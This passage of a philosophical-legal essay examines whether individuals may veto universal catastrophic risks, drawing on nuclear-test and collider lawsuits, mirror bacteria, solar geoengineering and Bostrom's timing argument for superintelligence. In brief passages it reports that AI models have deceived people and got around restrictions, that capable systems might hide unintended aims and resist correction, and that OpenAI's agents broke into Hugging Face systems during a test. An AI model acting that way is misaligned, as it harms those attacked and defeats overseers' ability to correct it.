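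The committee nevertheless refused to hear the case, because the citizens had not faced an existing or imminent violation of their right to life "specific to each of them". That phrase seems to mean that each person must really be in danger. Requiring each person's danger to differ from everyone else's would make little sense after the committee had accepted mass complaints. The missiles could have drawn an attack on the Netherlands only if a war had started. On this reading, a universal risk could make everyone a victim if it were close enough, whereas under the D.C. Circuit's rule even an imminent danger to all of humanity might give nobody standing.

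### The end of the world in Hawaii and Karlsruhe

CERN, the European organization for particle physics, built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border. The collider smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator did. A few people feared the collisions would destroy the Earth.

In March 2008, two residents of Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for its Large Hadron Collider. They thought the collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. They also feared a runaway reaction started by a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. They asked the court to stop the collider until the agencies had complied with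 an American environmental law.

That law covers only major actions by the federal government. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and had no vote in CERN's council. According to Tan, the government had also argued that Sancho had not alleged an injury particular to him, because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the whole world. The judge did not rule on this argument. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

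Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The court held that he lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and had shown no credible threat of harm, according to the ruling printed in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The judges added that an order against the American government would not help him, because CERN ran the collider and was not a party to the case. They did not deny him standing on the ground that everyone shared the danger.

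A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from CERN, had a better chance, since Germany is a member of CERN with a vote. She wanted the German government to use its influence to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached, until someone had disproved the danger by experiment or observation. Lower courts refused, so she appealed to Germany's constitutional court in Karlsruhe.

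The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) did not object that the complainant shared the danger with everyone else. It excused her from finishing the ordinary proceedings first, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before they ended. The court also stated a principle that favors people in her position. The state has a duty to protect life, and the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. A scientific project may go ahead only if current science practically rules out an apocalypse. If specialists are seriously discussing such a danger, or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take precautions and must not help create the danger.

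She lost because she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. She relied partly on unpublished ideas that nobody had worked out even in outline. The judges required at least a coherent account, however large the feared harm. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. They regarded purely hypothetical dangers as a burden that all citizens of a technological society have to bear.

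### Does it matter that everyone shares the danger?

Only the D.C. Circuit's ruling rests squarely on the risk being universal. Its rule would be very strange as a moral principle, because it would let a polluter escape a complaint by endangering more people. If a company poisons one family's well, the family can sue, and each family would be in just as much danger if the company poisoned everybody's water. Francis's view that other people's claims do not change the strength of one's own applies here too.

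A court order closing one well affects one family, but an order ending American nuclear tests would also have bound citizens who wanted the tests for protection against the Soviet Union. When people disagree about a decision that must be the same for all of them, there is a good moral reason to let a body that represents them all decide. That reason concerns only who should decide. It doesn't show that the risk wrongs nobody, and legislators can't tell whether the objectors are right from the fact that a court turned them away.

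This division of labor is harder to defend when the people at risk have no representatives. The Marshall Islanders could not vote for Congress. They also alleged a particular danger to their own food, so the objection to shared injuries did not clearly apply to them. Judge Keech held that the Constitution did not protect them, that he probably had no jurisdiction over their claim, and that only governments, acting through diplomacy, could enforce the treaties they cited. A United Nations council had already rejected their petition in 1956. Most of the people whom American AI companies endanger are in a similar position because they live abroad.

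Deferring to legislatures also makes more sense when they have decided something. Congress had authorized the nuclear tests and had put more than $500 million into the collider. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, found that AI regulation dealt with narrower problems, such as privacy and consumer safety, and left out the risk of extinction. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A legislature's silence about a private company's project is much weaker evidence of approval than years of public funding, although a judge might still treat it as consent, and Keech did note that Congress had done nothing to restrict the tests.

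### When the calculation might be wrong

The collider has now run for years without harming anyone, and in 2012 it gave physicists the first direct evidence of the Higgs boson. If each person had held a veto over universal risks, Wagner could have stopped the collider, and no physicist could have overruled him. This is a serious problem for proposals to give people a veto without requiring a reason.

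Wagner should have lost because the physicists had a good argument that the collider was safe before they switched it on. They needed that argument in advance because the Earth's survival afterwards could not justify the decision, just as the empty chamber does not excuse Smith's gunman. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed planets and stars, astronomers would not see so many of them intact.

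Even a good argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

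Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Lowering the calculated risk barely reduces that total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Under the same assumptions, the total would still be about one in a million.

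A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. American physicists made a serious error in 1954 when they predicted the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in the Marshall Islands. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The islanders therefore had reason to distrust official predictions when they sued four years later.

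Physicists had also made a mistake in the safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island. They relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived so far. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so survival alone is weak evidence of safety. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

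Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider would have to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million risk meant 6,500 expected deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not settle the question.

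This may be too severe. CERN's case on black holes rested on three arguments. Physicists expected any black hole to evaporate at once. A lasting one could be dangerous when made in the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which they did not expect either. And if they were wrong about both, black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have been trapped in dense stars and destroyed them long ago. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, so a mistake in one would not make it likely. Still, nobody can calculate the chance that they share a hidden error, so the dispute between Ord and colleagues and a defender of CERN is about judgment as much as physics.

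The formula cannot by itself justify a veto, because someone could use it against any activity. Even a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless could contain an error. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. By this reasoning, an objector must offer a plausible mechanism for the harm, which the German judges also demanded.

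### How a judge could weigh the end of the world

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asks what would happen if a lawsuit against the collider got past standing and jurisdiction. Courts rarely forbid an activity merely because it is risky. In an ordinary negligence case somebody has already been hurt, but a judge asked to stop an activity before any accident has to guess whether it will injure anyone. People who want protection also usually turn to regulators or the police rather than courts.

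But judges can stop an activity because of the risk it poses. During the Second World War, a railroad in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars supporting its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, reasoning that a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. In 1946 a federal appeals court reversed his decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

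Taken literally, those words would bring back the paralysis problem, since running trains is itself a gamble with human life. But the court had evidence of much more than a bare possibility. Both sides agreed that the company was removing the pillars, the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and the railroad's expert witnesses had testified to the danger. The remaining doubt was whether a slide would catch a train.

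One test for a temporary injunction asks whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions, and whether refusing the injunction would cause far more hardship than granting it. Johnson observes that the second part is easy to apply, since years of delay for physics and thousands of idle workers weigh little against the loss of the planet. The decision then depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge who may have to hold the hearing within days cannot check the physics.

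Expert witnesses are less help than usual. Most people who understand the collider are particle physicists whose careers depend on such machines, and its opponents fear for their lives, so almost nobody is neutral. American judges can exclude unreliable science by considering whether a theory can be tested and whether specialists generally accept it. But the only way to confirm the black hole theory is for a black hole to destroy the Earth, and general acceptance means less when the specialists are judging their own experiment.

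Weighing costs against benefits does not solve the judge's problem either. The American judge Richard Posner tried it for the Long Island collider. He estimated benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion, and a one-in-a-million risk over ten years of a $500 trillion loss, which adds an expected loss of $500 million. The project therefore had a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed the benefits to $3 billion and the possible loss to $180 trillion, figures he considered equally reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the result is even less stable, because a risk of one in a trillion outweighs any benefit while a risk of zero adds no cost.

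Johnson suggests that judges instead examine the potential for weak theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias. A judge can investigate much of this without doing the physics. She can ask, for example, whether the people who declared a project safe also worked on it, whether outsiders could check their calculations, and how they responded when someone found a mistake. This approach suits AI well, because AI companies' own staff do much of the safety testing, and a judge would find their emails and test results easier to interpret than equations about black holes.

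### What an objector should have to show

These cases suggest a reasonable standard of evidence. An objector should explain how the project could cause the harm, in enough detail for others to check. Her account should fit what is already known, and she should answer the best objections to it. She should be able to point to some qualified people who have examined the danger and cannot rule it out, but she should not need a majority, because the majority may have a stake in the project. She should also show that stopping this project would reduce the danger. Wagner could not show this because he sued a government that did not run the collider. She should not have to prove that disaster is likely, since even a small chance of extinction may be too much.

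Wagner and the woman from Zurich would fail this test, and Pauling might pass. Judge Keech acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the effects of fallout, and nobody doubted that it spread around the world. In Pauling's case, it was difficult to weigh the harm against national defense.

The German judges required a coherent danger that specialists cannot exclude, but not scientific consensus. Objectors to frontier AI meet most of this standard. Researchers have discussed for years how a capable system could acquire aims its developers did not intend, hide them and resist correction. Senior researchers at the AI companies put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, but they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century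 at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The later steps of the mechanism have less support than the earlier ones. Developers have seen models deceive people and get around restrictions, but nobody has seen one defeat a government's determined effort to shut it down. Objectors also have trouble choosing which model to sue over. A lawsuit over a model already in use may fail because the model is too weak to kill everyone, and one over a future model may fail because the danger is not imminent. The standard is easiest to meet for a project whose stated goal is superintelligence.

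The formula from Ord and colleagues matters much less for AI than it did for the collider. It greatly increases a calculated risk of one in a billion, but hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent. It can also lower the estimates of objectors who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose an argument puts the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99 percent, but the argument has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is only 10 percent if it is flawed. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 10, or about 55 percent. That is still terrible, so the correction hardly changes what should be done.

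Requiring objectors to meet a standard of evidence turns an individual veto into something closer to a right to a hearing, in which a well-supported warning obliges the developer or the government to respond. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a broadly similar duty, under the right to life and the precautionary principle, to regulate the risk of extinction from AI even though its probability is uncertain.

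### California sues over something that happened

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

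This lawsuit avoids most of the difficulties that defeated Pauling and Wagner. The attack happened and had an identifiable victim, so the court does not have to decide whether a feared event is possible. OpenAI is based in California, whereas CERN had immunity in its host countries. A state that sues on behalf of its public represents everyone in it, so it does not face the objection that its complaint is the same as everyone else's.

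But the case doesn't give individuals the power to refuse the risk. State officials decide whether to sue and whether to settle, and a Californian who wants OpenAI to stop cannot make them continue the suit. If the state won, it would establish only that OpenAI had been careless in one incident, and a company could be much more careful and still impose a risk of extinction.

Such lawsuits may still help objectors by making evidence public. Johnson describes an 1892 case in which a New York court refused to stop a neighbor's blasting but invited the plaintiff to return if he gathered enough evidence of danger. Objectors to AI could likewise return to court with new evidence after each serious accident, provided that these accidents happen before one that kills everyone.

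## Mirror bacteria and solar geoengineering: how much depends on what refusal costs

Going back to court after each accident helps only if a small accident comes first. People have also tried to refuse technologies before anyone has used them. Two examples are mirror bacteria and solar geoengineering. As with advanced AI, a few people could start something everyone would have to live with. The two differ sharply in what people would lose by refusing them.

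### Scientists who gave up their own project

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made entirely of the opposite forms. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had created any by November 2026, but that scientists might be able to within 10 to 30 years.

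In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check in nature recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop them. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) reports that the scientists' conclusion holds unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

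Several of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, describe starting work on a mirror cell around 2018 to study simple life without contamination from ordinary cells and to produce drugs that the body would not break down. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* adds that companies could use mirror bacteria to make medicines. Viruses can wipe out whole vats of the ordinary bacteria they use now, at great expense, but probably could not infect mirror bacteria. The same qualities would make mirror bacteria dangerous outside a laboratory.

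Most of the medical benefit doesn't require mirror organisms. Chemists already make mirror molecules without them, and a molecule cannot multiply or spread. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a workshop at which one participant said that mirror molecules offer significant opportunities and few risks. Adamala and Glass doubt that mirror life offers any benefit people cannot get in another way. If they are right, the world would lose some knowledge and perhaps some cheaper manufacturing by refusing to create it, and a few scientists would lose the careers they had planned, which some of them have accepted.

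### An easy case for a veto

Mirror bacteria would have every feature that is supposed to justify a veto over AI. Only a few laboratories could create them, most people impose no comparable risk on those laboratories, nobody could escape the danger by moving, and no fund could compensate for a catastrophe on that scale. The argument for a veto also needs the claim that what is lost by refusing does not defeat a person's objection. That claim is easy to accept for mirror bacteria because so little would be lost by not creating them.

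Scientists and funders have mostly refused already. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders now refuse to pay for such work, and that a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. But as of February 2026 there was no moratorium, and Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to a list of topics open to misuse.

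This wide agreement makes mirror bacteria a poor test of whether people hold vetoes. If the danger is anything like what the 38 scientists fear, a regulator who weighed harms against benefits would forbid the organisms, and a majority of voters very probably would too. A veto matters only when one person's refusal would stop something that the regulator and the voters would allow.

The scientists did not ask for a veto, either. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to create the organisms. Strong evidence of safety would reopen the question, and a person who still objected could not close it. It may be possible to meet that burden, or at least to study whether it can be met. Ireland describes a list of experiments, drawn up by a British policy organization, that would test whether immune systems fail to notice mirror molecules. The experiments would not bring anyone closer to building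 a mirror cell.

Not all biologists think the world would lose little by refusing to create mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. He compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. Nobody in the 1940s could have listed what people would do with transistors, so a ban would have prevented far more good than anyone could have known, and the same might be true of a ban on mirror life.

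But people can withdraw a refusal when they learn more, whereas nobody could recall bacteria that had spread around the world. Unknown benefits are a reason to keep studying the question, but they don't clearly justify an irreversible step. Ellington's other worry, that regulators will restrict too much, is harder to dismiss. Biologists disagree about whether to build certain mirror components, which would make useful molecules cheaper but would also bring mirror life closer. A veto over those components could deprive patients of new drugs, so the harm from refusing depends on how much the veto covers.

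Refusal may also become harder to enforce. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a March 2026 warning from the UN's scientific advisory board that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people could attempt it. At present, a refusal would have to bind only a few laboratories, none of which is known to be trying to create mirror life.

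### A balloon in Sápmi

Refusing solar geoengineering is much more likely to hurt somebody than refusing mirror bacteria. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. In the most widely discussed version, aircraft or balloons would release tiny particles into the upper atmosphere, with a cooling effect similar to that of volcanic eruptions. Clark's *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering* gives an estimated cost of about $30 billion a year, or less than $4 for each person on Earth. Several governments could afford that alone, and everyone else would have to live with the effects.

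Harvard scientists planned a small experiment called SCoPEx to study how such particles behave. The first flight, planned for 2021, would test only the balloon and equipment, without releasing any particles. They chose to launch it from the Esrange Space Center in northern Sweden, which lies in Sápmi, the homeland of the Sámi people.

The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organizations in four countries, objected in February 2021. In a second letter that June, it asked Harvard to stop all its work on solar geoengineering, anywhere in the world. Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, reports that 35 indigenous groups signed this letter. By then, an advisory committee had recommended suspending the flight. The Council thought manipulating the climate contradicted its understanding of how to live in harmony with nature, and called the technology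 "not something we see as a part of our chosen future". Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything.

The case is an odd example of a veto over risk. A balloon that releases nothing cannot change the climate, and even later experiments of this kind would release very little. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) mentions proposals to release a few hundred grams of material. The Council was objecting to the future that the experiment might lead to. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann have a similar fear about British field trials, and warn that even small ones could help to develop a technology that "somebody else (think Musk, Trump or Putin)" might use on a large scale.

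O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that such critics overlook a narrower purpose, improving the climate models that any decision would depend on. Both sides may be right, since the same knowledge could reveal a danger and help someone deploy the technology. AI safety research at the frontier raises the same difficulty. If people can refuse only the final, dangerous step, they may be too late to stop anyone, but letting them refuse every step that could lead to it would also let them block research that endangers nobody.

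The Council's standing also depends on what it was refusing. The Sámi had a good claim to a say over flights from their own homeland, but the Council's request to end the research worldwide would also have decided the matter for people in much hotter countries, whom it did not represent. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks the university should have told the Council that it respectfully disagreed and found another site. He would still give indigenous groups a much stronger voice in such decisions, because future generations cannot take part in the debate and he considers the ecological outlook common among indigenous peoples the best available substitute for the views of those generations. This voice would be a right to be heard, and Risse expects that universities would sometimes decide against the groups after listening to them.

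### Who pays for a refusal

The case for solar geoengineering is strongest for poor people in hot places. Clark discusses an argument by David Keith, a leading researcher on the technology, that even if the world stopped adding to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere by 2050, dangerous heat waves and storms would continue and would harm the global poor most. If the world took longer to stop, they would suffer more. Under the policies in place when Clark wrote, the world was heading for 2.7 degrees of warming by the end of the century.

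Nobody can say exactly how much solar geoengineering would help. According to a review that O'Loughlin and Visioni cite, models predict that nearly every region would have a climate closer to its historical one than it would under continued warming. But their predictions differ for particular regions, especially for rainfall. A farmer might escape a deadly heat wave but lose the rains he depends on. *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a statement from campaigners against the technology, reports that a United Nations working paper in May 2026 found that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response". If that finding is right, people would lose much less by refusing the technology than Keith believes.

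The harm done by refusing also depends on what other people would do instead. Keith and Joshua Horton argue that rich countries owe the global poor research into solar geoengineering, because those countries will probably not cut emissions fast enough. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin doubts that rich countries would cool the planet for the benefit of the poor if they care too little about the poor to cut their emissions. Horton and Keith can answer that rich countries might help the poor by accident while cooling the planet for themselves.

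Clark asks both sides to keep their assumptions about governments consistent. Supporters of solar geoengineering should not assume selfish governments when explaining why it is needed and generous ones when describing its use. Opponents make the reverse mistake if they trust governments to make a fast and costly energy transition but not to use solar geoengineering responsibly. She recommends assuming throughout that powerful countries will keep pursuing what they see as their own interests.

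Her rule helps in judging any refusal. A person who refuses solar geoengineering because the world should cut emissions has named a better option, but if nobody will take it, the refusal leaves others exposed to the heat. Unlike refusing mirror bacteria, refusing geoengineering is not fully reversible, because a change of mind in 20 years will not help people who have died in heat waves by then.

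### Three kinds of consent

Wong's 2016 paper considers whether explicit, implied or hypothetical consent could make solar geoengineering legitimate. Wong doubts that explicit consent would be valid even if a government could ask everyone affected. Consent is normally valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to and could have declined, but the science is deeply uncertain and nobody could opt out of the effects.

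A government relying on implied consent might argue that people who already accept a technology with a similar level of risk accept this one too. This argument requires a common measure that experts can use to declare two risks similar. It also assumes that people apply the same values in every area of life and do not change them over time. Wong observes that whoever controlled the measure could end up deciding for everyone else.

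Defenders of hypothetical consent have to imagine conditions for the choice that everyone can accept, which is especially hard here. The Saami Council seems to think humanity should not manage nature at all. Someone with that view and someone who sees the climate as an engineering problem disagree about what makes a good society, so there may be no neutral conditions under which both would consent.

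Wong also draws on the anthropologist Steve Rayner, who matched explicit consent with direct democracy, implied consent with markets and hypothetical consent with hierarchies. Under a representative government, people might need to consent only to the institutions, not to each decision. Wong concludes that anyone who insists on explicit consent should first defend the political order it belongs to. This is a serious challenge to defenders of an individual veto, because only explicit consent lets a person refuse. Even direct democracy would not usually give individuals a veto, since the majority usually wins.

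Lawford-Smith thinks a worldwide vote is possible in principle, by asking a large representative sample. She ran an experiment in Australia and found that people would not authorize solar geoengineering. She concludes that if others would answer the same way, no single country or company may go ahead. But Australians are rich by world standards, and a sample from Bangladesh or Niger might answer differently.

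### Can a polluter refuse?

In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) challenge the right to refuse more directly. They hold that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal by the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. The idea has some appeal, since a man who carelessly sets his house on fire can hardly forbid his neighbors to put it out, even if the water will ruin his furniture.

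The best answer is that their principle disqualifies too few refusals for the project to go ahead. Suppose the tenth of humanity that emits the most loses its say. That leaves 7.2 billion people who have done much less to cause the problem, and under a rule of individual vetoes, any one of them could still block the project. Some would have excellent reasons to do so. A farmer who emits almost nothing, for example, might fear that the project will disrupt the monsoon.

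Applying the principle to countries instead of people would remove more refusals, but unfairly. A newborn American and a Sámi reindeer herder whose government exports oil have caused almost no emissions, yet both would have to live with the risk. The man with the burning house loses his right to object because of what he did, which is no reason for his neighbor's child to lose hers.

The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith describes a further difficulty in *Who May Geoengineer II*, though he isn't discussing Pacaol and Tumulak. He argues that the victims of climate injustice, such as the Marshall Islands, have the strongest claim to use solar geoengineering and the least ability to do so. The countries that could do it well mostly grew rich by burning fossil fuels, and they have the weakest claim. So if the world set aside the polluters' refusals, the country that went ahead would probably be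 another polluter, acting in its own interests.

He suggests vulnerable countries could delegate the work to a stronger partner, as Estonia relies on NATO for its defense. They would need real control over what was done in their name, and he doubts a small nation could easily keep control of a partner like the European Union or SpaceX.

Even if the argument from earned consent succeeded for the climate, it would apply poorly to AI. A person who refuses AI research may delay a cure for cancer and so leave patients worse off. But she did not cause their illness, so they cannot use that as an answer to her refusal.

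### Ana and Ben

The symmetry reply does not depend on blaming the person who refuses, as a small example shows. Ana and Ben live alone on an island, and a visiting engineer offers to build a machine that has a 1 percent chance of exploding and killing them both. The machine would also make a medicine for Ben, whose illness otherwise has a 20 percent chance of killing him. Ana is healthy and would gain nothing.

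Ana refuses to accept building the machine, and Ben refuses to accept not building it. If both refusals are binding, both options are forbidden, but one of them has to happen because the island will either have the machine or not.

In general form, the reply runs as follows.

1. Suppose each person may veto any option that leaves her facing a grave risk she has not accepted.
2. In some situations every option, including doing nothing, leaves somebody facing such a risk.
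3. Somebody may then veto every option.
4. But one of the options will occur, whatever anyone vetoes.
5. So in these situations the vetoes cannot all bind.

This shows that a right to refuse cannot cover both building and not building. It leaves open whether Ana's objection is mistaken and whether the engineer should build. Anyone who wants Ana to have a veto has to explain why Ben lacks one, for instance by arguing that imposing a risk is worse than withholding a benefit.

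The problem doesn't arise with mirror bacteria because hardly anyone is in Ben's position. With solar geoengineering, many people may be in Ben's position and many in Ana's. A farmer who fears both the heat and the loss of the rains is in both.

### Coase's confectioner

Ronald Coase made the underlying point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples is an English lawsuit between neighbors. A confectioner had used noisy machinery in his kitchen for many years when a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The doctor found that he could not work there and persuaded a court to stop the noise, which protected him by harming the confectioner. Coase argued that a judge in such a case has to choose which of the two will suffer and should try to avoid the more serious harm, rather than ask only how to restrain the person making the noise.

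Coase called such problems reciprocal because preventing harm to one party would also hurt someone else. On George Fletcher's test, the harm ran one way, because the confectioner's noise disturbed the doctor and the doctor made none in return. The risk from AI can likewise be reciprocal in Coase's sense but not in Fletcher's. Evidence that AI companies endanger people who do not endanger them therefore does not refute the symmetry reply.

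Coase showed that protecting one party from harm means harming the other, but he did not show that the two harms are equally large or matter equally. If the confectioner's machinery had released poison into the air, nobody would have thought his lost sales comparable to his neighbor's injury.

### Who gains when nothing changes

A supporter of vetoes might prefer a simple rule that nobody builds anything until everyone agrees. The political scientist Douglas Rae criticized rules of this kind in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). A unanimity rule protects each person from changes they reject, but it doesn't require anyone's consent to keep the existing arrangement. If a proposal fails, the people who suffer under that arrangement must go on suffering, although they never consented to it either.

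Suppose a factory fills a valley with smoke. Under a unanimity rule, its owner can block any proposal to clean the air, even if a thousand neighbors support it. If the factory did not exist yet, any neighbor could use the same rule to stop him from building it. So the rule favors whoever gains from the default, whether or not that person deserves protection. On the island, Ana wins as long as the machine doesn't exist. If the engineer had already built one, Ben could stop Ana from having it removed.

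Gordon Tullock, who published a response to Rae, had defended unanimity as an ideal in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), written with James Buchanan. Their defense relies on bargaining. If clean air is worth more to the neighbors than the smoke is to the owner, they can pay him to stop, and then everyone agrees. By the same reasoning, Ben could offer Ana enough to make her accept a 1 percent risk.

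Bargaining can make a unanimity rule workable in small groups, but it doesn't remove Rae's complaint. The neighbors have to pay the owner to stop polluting their air, and if they can't afford to, they keep coughing. Ben may own nothing Ana wants, or she may realize that he is desperate and demand almost everything he has. When lives are at stake, it matters a lot who has to buy the other's consent.

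Buchanan and Tullock thought that the more a decision could hurt the losing side, the closer the voting rule should be to unanimity. But they did not recommend unanimity for most real decisions, because bargaining gets harder as the group grows and any member can hold out for more. Seeking unanimity among 8 billion people would be hopeless. On their view, a project that might kill everyone could reasonably require far more than a bare majority, but not the agreement of every person.

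### Ways out

There are three ways to break the deadlock between Ana and Ben: favor the default, rank their complaints, or treat neither complaint as a veto.

Privileging the default means the machine stays unbuilt until both agree. The rule is clear, and it suits mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and almost nobody wants. But it needs a defense against Rae, and it favors whoever acts first. A country that cooled the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere would have to keep replacing them as they fell out, and stopping suddenly could bring the suppressed warming back within years. Continuing would then look like the default, and people who had never agreed to the cooling would need everyone's permission to end it. AI companies have already begun, so a rule that protects whatever is happening now would protect them. Ana's supporters need a default that does not depend on who acted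 first, such as the absence of the new risk, and they have to explain why Ben should accept it.

Another possibility is to rank the complaints. The machine raises Ana's risk of death from zero to 1 percent, and lowers Ben's from 20 percent to 1 percent if the medicine always works. By size alone, Ben's complaint is 19 times stronger. Ana's can still prevail if imposing a risk counts more than 19 times as heavily as leaving someone exposed to one. If 20 healthy people lived on the island with Ben and their complaints could be added together, theirs would slightly outweigh his. If each complaint has to stand alone, Ben's would outweigh any number of them. In every case, the winner prevails because of what she or he stands to lose, and refusing adds nothing. If Ana's risk were one in a billion, she could refuse just as firmly, but her complaint would rank far below Ben's.

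Ana and Ben could also give up the idea that either of them has a veto, and look for a fair way to decide. They might first ask the engineer for a third option, such as a safer machine, or one on an uninhabited island nearby. Mirror molecules are such an option, since they offer most of the medical benefits of mirror bacteria without the organisms. If there is no third option, Ana and Ben might toss a coin, since a vote between them would end in a tie. Ana may find it monstrous that a coin could entitle anyone to gamble with her life, but the same coin would also decide whether Ben faces a one-in-five chance of dying.

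## Bostrom's surgery comparison: what people now alive could lose by waiting

On the island, Ben is dying and Ana is healthy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that with AI nearly everyone is in Ben's position, because aging will kill the healthy too. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

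Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Russell and others have used. Someone who declines to play goes home safely. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few months without a bypass operation. Her chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works she gains many healthy years. She could also wait for a more skillful surgeon and risk dying first.

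Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction strongly affects his results.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. This is the global life expectancy of about 73 minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, rounded. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that everyone will permanently have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average.

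Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Never launching gives the average person 40 years, and launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

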